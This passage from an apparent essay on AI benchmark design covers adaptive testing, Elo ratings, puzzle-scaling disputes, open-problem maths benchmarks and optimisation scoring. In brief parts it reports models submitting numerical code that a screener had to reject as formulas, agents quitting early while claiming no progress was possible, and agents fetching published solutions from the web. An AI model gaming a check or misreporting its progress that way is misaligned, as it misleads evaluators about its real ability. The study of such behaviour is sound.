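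The puzzle has a solution for any number of discs, so the scale is limited by the length of the answer a model can write out. Some other puzzles have no solution above a certain size.

### Picking tasks to suit the model

Adaptive testing needs a calibrated pool, meaning a set of tasks whose difficulties the evaluator already knows. The test then works like this:

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability.
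2. Give it the task whose difficulty is closest to that guess, because a task with a 50% pass rate is the most informative.
3. Raise the estimate after a pass and lower it after a fail.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough.

Adaptive testing can save a lot of runs. In the earlier example of a mixed test with 300 tasks, the 100 tasks with a 50% pass rate supplied 25 of the 35 units of information. An adaptive test that used only those tasks would keep 71% of the information with a third of the runs.

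The scale still ends at the hardest task in the pool that any model has passed, because the test has no difficulty estimates for harder tasks.

A generator could add harder tasks to the pool, but someone would have to predict their difficulty before any model had solved them. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) calls such prediction underdeveloped and warns that one measure of its accuracy can mislead. *ClawLoop* (2026), a training system, generates tasks to match a model's current level, but only roughly. It generates 1,024 tasks per round and discards 34% to 54% of them because the model solves them on every attempt or on none.

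### Opponents that improve

Chess players have long used Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated R_A should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

against an opponent rated R_B, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each game the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. If K is 32, beating an equal opponent adds 16 points and beating one who is 400 points weaker adds about 3.

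The Elo formula is the item response formula in different units, with an opponent instead of a task. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rate models and test cases on one scale. Every model and test case starts with the same rating, and a model loses more points for failing an easy case than a hard one.

Contests between models stay informative as long as the players are evenly matched, and each new model is also a new opponent. If one model wins every game against the strongest opponent available, its rating can't show how far ahead it is. Ratings are also purely relative, since adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. If all players improve equally, their ratings stay the same, so an evaluator who wants to measure progress has to keep old versions in the pool. A single scale also assumes that a player who beats B will beat anyone B beats, which isn't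 true of every game.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 the Tower of Hanoi became the centre of an argument about whether AI models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the results. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs. Around that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. The paper suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers.

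In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test's design. At about 10 tokens (word fragments) per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full answer for 12 discs but not 13, and models sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's test counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

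The objection about River Crossing is right. Apple dropped those sizes from its revised version, although it attributes the change to a shift in the puzzle's dynamics. It also dropped towers of more than 12 discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later used only the Tower of Hanoi because it is solvable at every size.

The token limit explains much less. The solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, 4% of the allowance, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move with eight discs typically came around move 40 of 255, which is hard to attribute to the token limit.

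These early errors don't fit a constant error rate either. At a constant rate, a model that typically goes wrong around move 40 would solve a 5-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Extra discs seem to have made each move harder for these models, perhaps because there was more to keep track of.

A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), supported parts of both positions. It asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still failed at around 8 discs. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty in that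 puzzle because a larger boat allows many more solutions.

Only some newer models get further on such puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model collapsed at its fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level and no model passed the fifth. Those two models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

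Changing the set-up around a model can matter more than changing the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a flawless run on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. One way to make such runs easier is to split them into single steps. In the version that *LEAD* (2026) describes, the model sees only the current position and writes one move and the resulting position, so it never has to work through a long history.

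### Checking whether higher levels are harder

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) examined what a difficulty setting changes in *ArgGYM*, which generates problems in defeasible reasoning. In this kind of reasoning, a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it, as when new evidence forces a lawyer to drop a claim. ArgGYM has 12 kinds of task, such as working out which claims survive a set of attacks or adding an argument that overturns a claim. Difficulty levels go up to 15, and higher levels have longer chains of inference, more attacking arguments and more distractions. The main test has 1,440 problems, and a symbolic engine provides the basis for marking every answer.

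Scores fell as the level rose. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, solved 88.1% of the problems on levels 1–5 and 76.5% on levels 11–15. The score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 45.2% to 16.0%.

To find out why, Deveci and colleagues pooled the results of 20 model configurations, none of them Gemini models. In a regression with level as the only predictor, a higher level predicted lower success on 11 of the 12 tasks. When they added the structure of each problem, including the depth of inference and the number of attackers, level had no detectable association with success on 11 of the 12. For four of the tasks, the table shows the change in the log-odds of success per standard deviation of level (about four levels), with 95% intervals.

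| Task | Level alone | With structure included |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which claims stand | −1.37 (−1.68 to −1.13) | −0.59 (−1.47 to 0.43) |
| Recover the support for a claim | −1.22 (−1.35 to −1.09) | −0.19 (−0.74 to 0.34) |
| Turn a description into a formal theory | −0.75 (−1.14 to −0.48) | +0.46 (−0.74 to 1.35) |
| Overturn a claim, strict rules allowed | −0.54 (−0.67 to −0.44) | −0.49 (−0.95 to −0.08) |

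A change of −1.37 would take a model from a 50% success rate to 20%.

The levels may still be meaningful. The level setting works by changing the structure of the problems, so level should have little effect when structure is held constant. The second set of estimates is also much less precise, because level and structure rise together and a regression can't easily separate them. In the first row the interval becomes more than three times as wide, and an effect of −0.59 would still matter in practice.

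The analysis does show that each level combines several features, not all of which make a task harder. On the task of deciding which claims stand, longer chains of inference lowered accuracy on individual claims in 19 of the 20 configurations, but asking about more claims didn't lower it in any. The same gap between levels can therefore mean a large difference in difficulty or almost none, and evaluators would do better to report the features themselves. Deveci and colleagues never presented their levels as calibrated measures of difficulty.

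The same setting can make a task harder for one model and easier for another. ArgGYM has two versions of a task about overturning a claim, both built from the same problems. One version also allows strict rules, and it accepts only shorter answers because strict rules make shorter solutions possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.7% on the version without strict rules and 60.0% on the version with them, while Qwen3.5-9B rose from 20.8% to 44.2%, so no single difficulty number can describe the change for both models.

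A generator also produces unlimited training problems. Fresh questions stop a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it to be good at one generator's kind of problem. After training on ArgGYM problems, a small Qwen model's success rate on new ones rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Its success rate on levels 13–15, which were not in its training, rose from 6.2% to 38.4%. Its scores on 13 outside benchmarks changed by −0.8 to +5.4 points.

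### Levels for agents

Several 2026 benchmarks generate tasks in which agents use tools over many steps. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds virtual escape rooms from networks of tools and items. An agent has to use the output of one tool as the input of another, and some objects appear only after it has solved an earlier step. The difficulty setting is the number of nodes in the network, from 5 to 25. At least one person solved each of the 270 rooms, so the benchmark has no impossible cases like those that spoiled River Crossing.

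Sixteen models took the test, but only the best three attempted the hardest rooms. The table's last column shows what a model would score on 25 nodes if it got through each group of five nodes as often as it solved the 5-node rooms.

| | 5 nodes | 15 nodes | 25 nodes | 25 nodes if errors only add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.3% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 59% |
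| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 83.3% | 13.3% | 65% |

Claude Opus 4.6 declined about as much as length alone would cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse, so it must have had some further difficulty in the longest rooms. Guo and colleagues think models' main difficulty is carrying intermediate results through long chains of steps.

Of these three models, Opus 4.6 had the lowest score on the easiest rooms and the highest on the hardest. Only 30 rooms had 25 nodes, so its lead over GPT-5.4 could be luck, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be. In *Agentick* (2026), which has 37 generated tasks at four levels, the ranking also depends on the level, which a single average would not show. An agent trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, beat GPT-5 mini by 60.6% to 49.4% on the easy level but lost by 10.4% to 18.9% on the expert level.

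### Starburst

*Starburst* makes its task harder by withholding information. It is a puzzle game that its author created in 2024 to test human intelligence and later turned into an AI benchmark. The player has to work out the physical laws of a fictional universe from observations of its sky. Better instruments become available over the game's 20 stages, called eras, so finding the laws early is harder than finding them late. The score is the earliest era in which the player finds the laws.

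The original game had only 13 eras, and the models of late 2024 failed even the easiest. After the author added seven easier eras, models began to solve the game. GPT-4 solved it in era 17, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached era 10. Two of the author's friends solved it in eras 6 and 5.

According to its author, Starburst stayed far from saturated for nearly two years without requiring specialist knowledge because it can separate very clever players from exceptional ones. The human evidence for this is thin, coming from only three tests of 12 to 48 hours each. The author also admits that the difficulty rises unevenly, with the steepest step from era 10 to era 9. In era 10 the player has a complete map and a catalogue of every object, whereas in era 9 the player has only partial lists of sightings, with no labels showing which belong to the same object.

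A model could therefore improve a lot and still remain at era 10, so part of Starburst's resistance to saturation may come from one very large step. The author expects that step to stop models for perhaps a year or two. In February 2025 the author suspected, with low confidence, that o3 and its contemporaries would not pass an earlier barrier, but Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it less than two months later.

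### When one program solves every level

The main weakness of a size setting is that it can lengthen a task without requiring any new ability. For example, Lawsen asked for a program, and one that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 discs also works for 5 or 50, so a model that can write and run code passes either every level or none. The test's 20 or so levels then amount to one question, which nearly all good models now answer correctly.

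Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a maths exam in which students integrate by hand, although software could do it for them. The ban is reasonable for a study of unaided reasoning. But people increasingly use models as agents that can run code, and a collapse at 8 discs is weak evidence of what those agents can do.

Designers can instead use one setting for length and another for the reasoning required. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a schedule with blanks to fill and 25 candidates for each blank. More blanks make the task longer. The second setting adds decoys, which satisfy the rules for their own blank but break a rule for the whole schedule, such as a limit on total cost. Without decoys, the agent can fill each blank separately. Adding decoys while keeping the number of blanks at 15 lowered the scores of all three Qwen models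 tested. The full benchmark separated 13 open models well, with average scores from 0.6% to 84.9%. However, the agents had only a fixed set of query tools, and a search program could probably handle the decoys too.

Harder levels can remain harder even for agents with access to code. *Anchor* (2026) presents ERP-Bench, which has 300 generated tasks in the kind of software that companies use to plan production and purchasing. Coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones at least once in five attempts, while agents that used a web browser solved 46.5% and 7.7%. Most of the decline from easy to hard came from agents breaking a constraint that the task had stated explicitly. Agents that kept to all of a task's constraints usually made near-optimal decisions.

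## Problems nobody has solved: FrontierMath Open Problems and similar sets

Several groups now test models on problems whose answers nobody knows, mostly open questions in mathematics. An answer can't leak into training data before someone finds it, and the problems can be far harder than anything an exam writer could set. But the evaluator has to grade responses without an answer key.

### Hard to find, easy to check

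Some solutions, such as certain Hadamard matrices, are very hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Mathematicians believe one exists for every size divisible by four, but for about two decades the smallest such size without a known example was 668.

A grid of that size has 446,224 entries, so there are 2^446,224 ways to fill it in, far too many to search. Checking a proposed grid takes only two steps:

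1. Confirm that it has 668 rows and 668 columns and that every entry is +1 or −1.
2. Confirm that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 columns.

An ordinary computer can check a proposed solution in seconds. A program that does this without a stored answer is called a verifier.

The 668 grid is one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that Epoch AI launched with 14 problems in January 2026 and expanded to 50 in July. Each problem has its own verifier, and some verifiers check subtler properties. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23, with whole-number coefficients, whose Galois group is M23. A Galois group is the set of ways to rearrange a polynomial's roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. For most polynomials of degree 23, all 2.6 × 10^22 rearrangements qualify, but M23 contains only 10,200,960. According to the launch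 post, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a suitable polynomial would be quick to check, but no known technique, including large-scale search, can find one.

A standard way to test a candidate polynomial is to factor it modulo a prime and look at the degrees of the factors, which add up to 23. There are 1,255 ways to write 23 as a sum. If the Galois group is M23, then at all but a few exceptional primes only 12 of them can occur, such as 2 + 7 + 14. A typical polynomial has one of those 12 patterns at about 6% of primes, so a wrong answer would almost certainly fail within the first ten primes tested. If a candidate has only patterns among those 12 at thousands of primes, and enough different ones to rule out smaller groups, the evidence is overwhelming, though a strict proof takes a further calculation.

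According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a verifier may check only for strong numerical evidence. For example, some problems ask for a method that works for every whole number, and the verifier tests the method on large numbers for which nobody has a solution.

Verifiers can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. No answer can pass if there is no such object or if the smallest one is too big to check. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this is true of at least 10% of its problems and probably fewer than 40%. On that estimate, even a perfect mathematician would solve only 30 to 45 of the 50 problems, and nobody knows which ones.

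Epoch AI has also had to remove three problems because of limits in their verifiers. Two of the verifiers would have missed correct solutions, and the third problem might have needed a counterexample too large to check. One of the removed problems, which asked for a way to recognise knots that a single crossing change can untie, had been the launch post's example of a breakthrough.

### Ratings and credit

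Working mathematicians propose problems from their own research, and a three-member editorial board reviews how notable they are. Each problem belongs to one of four tiers:

- **Moderately interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were of this standard.
- **Major advance:** people across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
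- **Breakthrough:** the solution could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Contributors of the first 14 problems also guessed how long the most suitable mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving each one. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and they warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

The notability ratings have also proved shaky. The first AI solution was to a problem about hypergraphs that Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian thought a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal. Epoch AI removed the problem in July, having decided that it wasn't notable enough. In March it had dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution for similar reasons. Both decisions may be right, but if Epoch AI reassesses problems mainly after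 AI has solved them, the record will understate what AI has done.

Epoch AI gives new flagship models four attempts at each problem, with a million tokens of output per attempt. It retires a problem once anyone solves it, since later models could look up the answer, and it publishes no percentage scores.

Deciding who solved a problem has been harder than checking the solution. At first, Epoch AI credited AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's, and it relied heavily on the authors' accounts. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues found an M23 polynomial with the help of AI. One of them said the boundary between human and AI reasoning wasn't clear, so Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. A day later, it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, although the credit went to three people and Claude.

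In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for cases in which AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously, and applied it to several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions if the tally has only two categories, human and AI. A solution like the one for M23 could therefore count as human in August and as AI a month later, with no new facts about how the team found it.

### Matching digits

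HorizonMath uses a similar kind of check for formulas. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe its 113 problems, ten of which have known solutions and serve for calibration. Most of the 113 ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate. One such number comes from an integral in physics and is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro's answer was

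Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A program evaluates the formula and compares it with a reference value, usually to 20 digits. This one matched to 140.

A wrong formula is very unlikely to match 20 digits by accident, but a model can match them without finding a formula, for instance by returning code that computes the integral numerically. A language model therefore screens the answers for forbidden operations. It rejected 43 numerically correct answers from GPT-5.4 Pro and 50 from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

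The best accepted score was only 13, from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, made up of seven calibration problems and six new results. If the screener had wrongly passed even a tenth of the answers it rejected from the Codex set-up, that set-up's score would have risen by five points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screener is imperfect and that a matching formula is only a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

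HorizonMath's difficulty levels are also questionable. The easiest unsolved level is for problems that known techniques or near-term models can probably solve. One of them is to find three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10, but mathematicians don't know whether such squares exist.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Most open problems require a proof rather than an object or a formula. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose small trusted core verifies every step. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models Lean versions of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model could prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it could settle false conjectures too. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures,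 with a budget of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%.

The conjectures were open, but probably few people had tried to settle them. The team that collected them had asked Gemini to leave out famous problems. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references.

Models did much worse on conjectures that mathematicians care about. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of these problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models settled none, though one of them, Claude Fable 5, had settled 44% of the OEIS subset on a smaller budget. We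 can therefore infer little about how hard a problem is from the fact that it is unsolved.

Lean makes these tasks harder because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions, took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

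Lean also can't confirm that a formal statement matches the question the mathematician intended. When Adamczewski ran Opus 4.8's OEIS proofs through a second checker, five of the formal statements turned out to be defective, and the model's total fell from 147 to 144.

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) address the risk of impossible tasks by combining 90 open problems with 110 that people or AI systems solved during 2026. They tested seven agents on 50 of the problems, 40 of them already solved. Without access to the literature, each agent solved between 0 and 7 of the 40. With the live web, agents solved up to 27, but in 167 of the 181 successful attempts the agent had first fetched a page with the solution.

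Using problems that have since been solved reintroduces contamination. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solutions, so a newer model from the same developer may in effect have seen the answer. For each model, Yao and colleagues exclude such problems and any whose solution appeared before the model's training cutoff. This leaves only 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.1 Sol's score changes from 7 out of 40 to 4 out of 15, a higher rate but on very few problems.

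Many of the agents also gave up long before reaching the three-hour limit for each problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models typically stopped after about four minutes or less. Yao and colleagues resumed the same sessions and told the agents how much of their budget remained. Sonnet 5.5 went from 0 solutions to 4, and GPT-6.1 Sol from 2 to 7, so Sonnet's original zero was partly due to quitting early. But most of Sonnet's resumed attempts stalled, with the model repeating that no progress was possible. The open-weight models, which had kept going for longer on their own, gained at most one solution.

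### Models and people as judges

Many questions can't be checked formally, including most of those that people ask outside mathematics. UQ, which Nie, Liu and colleagues released in 2025, has 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Language models screen each answer, and people review those that pass. At launch, the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, though passing doesn't mean that an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues argue that ambiguous questions, brittle screening and the dependence on volunteers make UQ an unreliable measure of progress.

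*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, with four language models as the only judges of every solution. GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% on average, and the other six models solved between 2.4% and 7.0%. The judges also rated partial progress, and ranking the models by it changes the order below first place. GPT-5.6 Sol had more full solutions than Kimi K3 but fewer answers rated as at least substantial progress (63% against 74%).

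Astra came first with every judge, but its score ranged from 11.0% to 18.3% depending on which model did the judging. The judges disagreed even more about the other models:

| Judge | Solutions credited to OpenAI's two models | Solutions credited to the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol may favour models from its own developer, or it may catch errors that the other judges miss. Expert mathematicians and physicists could find out by grading a sample of the solutions, but Li and colleagues leave this to future work. Agreement among the judges is only partly reassuring, since they may all make the same mistakes.

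First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses human referees. Its contributors have already solved the problems but kept the solutions unpublished, so the problems are not strictly open, but each is known to be solvable and no model can have read the answer. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 experts graded 39 solutions to ten problems without knowing which of four AI systems had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade.

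The referees noticed things that a pass-or-fail check would miss. One system solved a problem in a new way that impressed them, but AI solutions often explained routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing from an earlier paper, in places line by line, without citing it. This kind of grading reveals much more about each solution, but testing a few systems on ten problems takes dozens of experts, and every new system requires another round of grading.

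### How long a list of open problems lasts

Any particular list of open problems can run out, although such a list seems less likely to saturate than an exam because human knowledge sets no upper limit and mathematicians keep posing new questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on November 20.

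If 32% of the remaining problems were solved every six months, half of such a list would be solved in about 11 months. The problems left over may be harder, which would slow this down, but the models are also improving.

Lists of other problems may last longer. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems posed. That 6% isn't directly comparable with the rate from djbinder's count, because the count covers everyone's efforts over six months and the most famous problems probably attract the most computing power. The count also doesn't record failed attempts or costs, so it shows how fast the problems on a list can be solved but not how likely a given model is to solve a given problem.

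Most of these results were general proofs. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results, and djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems. Among human results over the past decade, the share was a quarter. When Epoch AI launched its benchmark, it warned that AI might be especially suited to problems with easily checked answers. These figures suggest that AI's success extends well beyond such problems, so a benchmark limited to checkable objects leaves out much of what AI can now do.

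Like LiveBench, First Proof regularly replaces its problems, but its top scores are still nearing the ceiling. It ran a third batch of ten new problems in October 2026, four months after the second. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several models, solved nine, up from seven. OpenAI's model solved seven, up from five, and every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, so the batch still separated it from these two. But ProofCouncil missed only one problem, so another batch of the same difficulty could hardly measure its improvement.

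Solved problems also make it hard to compare models over time. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping the problems solved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This favours the new model, as does keeping only the tasks that an older model failed. Astra has solved five of the 68 Erdős conjectures over repeated attempts. If evaluators removed those five, Astra would by construction score zero on the other 63, and a newer model could beat it by solving just one.

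### Too few solutions to rank models

Until models start solving them, the same lists have the opposite fault, because most scores are at or near the floor.

| Benchmark | Problems | Models or set-ups tested | Most solved | Models or set-ups that solved none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| HorizonMath, unsolved problems | 103 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenFrontiers, no literature, resumed sessions | 40 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
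| OpenProblemBench | 82 | 7 | 9–15, depending on the judge | 0 |
| OEIS Open | 492 | 3 | 147 | 0 |

FrontierMath Erdős can't rank the four models that scored zero, and it gives only weak evidence that Astra is better than them. If all five models were equally good and each of the two solved problems had gone to one of them at random, there would still be a one-in-five chance of the same model solving both.

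Repeated attempts provide better evidence. In further runs, some with larger budgets, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so these successes were not luck. It solved three more problems in only some attempts and never solved the remaining 63. These runs cost over $220,000 in total.

The information formula from the first section, p(1 − p), shows how little such a test can measure. For Astra, the two problems it always solves and the 63 it never solves contribute almost nothing. The other three, one with a success rate of 1 in 2 and two with a rate of 1 in 3, together contribute about 0.7. If Astra had an even chance of solving each of the 68 problems, the total would be 17.

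OEIS Open is a far better measuring instrument. With 492 problems, each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, small enough to show that Opus 4.8 scores clearly higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash. But this works because the conjectures are easy enough for current models to settle a good share of them, and few mathematicians were waiting for the answers.

When only one or two important problems have been solved, each solution is more useful as a case study than as a data point. Epoch AI listed in advance several reasons to discount a solution. People may have supplied the main idea, or an overlooked paper may already have contained most of the solution. A company may have used a month of supercomputer time on a search that needed little insight, or the verifier may have accepted something easier than its author intended. A count of solved problems doesn't show any of this, so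 someone has to study how each solution was found.

A score can leave out the most interesting result. One of the 68 Erdős conjectures, from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, the largest number can be smaller than that fraction of 2^n if n is large enough. The conjecture was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open, but the solution cost $405, over the $300 limit, so it isn't included in Astra's score of 3%.

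## Scores with no known maximum: optimisation tasks and event forecasts

Most open problems are scored all or nothing, so a near miss counts the same as a bad guess. In an optimisation task, every valid solution can be measured, for example by the speed of a program or the length of a delivery route. Often nobody knows the best possible value, so the evaluator can keep giving credit for improvements. Forecasts of world events also lack a known maximum score, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and nobody knows where that limit lies.

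### Grading the quality of a solution

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains 156 computer science problems of this kind, 107 adapted from programming contests and 49 from research. In one, a program has to pack polyominoes (shapes made of unit squares) into the smallest possible grid. The evaluator checks that no pieces overlap and measures how much of the grid they cover. An expert's packing covered 87% and GPT-5's covered 47%.

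Each problem has a formula that turns the result into a score from 0 to 100. Usually a trivial solution gets 0 and an expert's gets 100. In another problem, a program draws a map of N countries on a grid of K × K cells, with a list of which countries must share a border and no other borders allowed. Smaller grids are better, and the score is

100 × (6 − K/N) / (6 − 1.5), limited to between 0 and 100

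where 1.5 is the ratio that the only known expert method achieves. For one map of five countries, GPT-5 needed a 15 × 15 grid, which gives a ratio of 3 and a score of 67. The expert's 7 × 7 grid has a ratio of 1.4 and scores 100. A 5 × 5 grid would also score 100, with about half the area.

Most FrontierCS scores have a maximum set by a human expert, even though nobody knows the best solution. One exception is a problem about packing squares, where the expert solution gets 95 and the last five points are for beating it. Mang and colleagues plan to use stronger reference solutions as models catch up. They can also tighten the time limits or use larger test cases without rewriting the problems.

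In December 2025, the best model on the contest problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29.4 with one attempt and no chance to run its code, compared with 95.4 for human experts. The benchmark has since grown to 238 problems, according to UK Government BEIS's *Frontier-CS*.

ALE-Bench uses 40 past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. In one of them, contestants write a program that draws a polygon under certain constraints, with two seconds of computing time per test case. The contest score is the sum over 150 hidden cases. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, the leaderboard converts each result into a "Performance" rating, on a scale of roughly 0 to 3,500, based on where it would have ranked among the human contestants. A solution can't rank higher than first, so the human contestants set a limit on this rating, although the contest score has no such limit.

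AI systems have already reached that limit in some contests. Sakana AI, which created ALE-Bench with AtCoder, reported in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* that its agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live contest in May 2025. The company says the agent beat all 804 human participants in a later contest, using $1,300 of compute. An agent in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) also beat the first-place human solution to the polygon problem.

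AlgoTune measures how much faster a model's numerical programs run than a reference solver. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that 70.6% of the released runs, from 18 models, beat the reference. If AlgoTune scored runs only on whether they beat the reference, most would pass and the size of the speedup would be lost.

### Two faults of pass-or-fail marking

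Dong and colleagues asked how much apparent saturation comes from the marking and how much from the tasks. They re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks and grouped each benchmark's top models into tiers, with more tiers meaning a more informative ranking. Going down the ranking, a model starts a new tier only if it is significantly worse than the highest-ranked model in the current tier.

The first fault they found is that a single pass or fail is too coarse a measure. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, the top ten agents are within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and adjacent agents differ by at most 1.4 points. A gap must be about 6.3 points for the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the ten agents form a single tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at the command line, also form a single tier. On OSWorld-Verified,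 where agents operate a desktop computer, there are two tiers.

Errors in the tests make this worse. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions on SWE-bench Verified. Rescoring the top 30 agents with these tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed. But randomly deleting the same share of passes also reversed about eight pairs, so the original order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise. Better tests and more tasks would both help with this problem.

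The second fault is that pass-or-fail marking gives no credit for beating the reference solution. To measure this effect, Dong and colleagues used the five benchmarks for which a numerical score is released for each run. They marked the same runs in three ways: pass or fail, partial credit up to the reference, and credit that continues beyond it. ALE-Bench's reference was the median human contestant. The table shows how many tiers the leading models formed.

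| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
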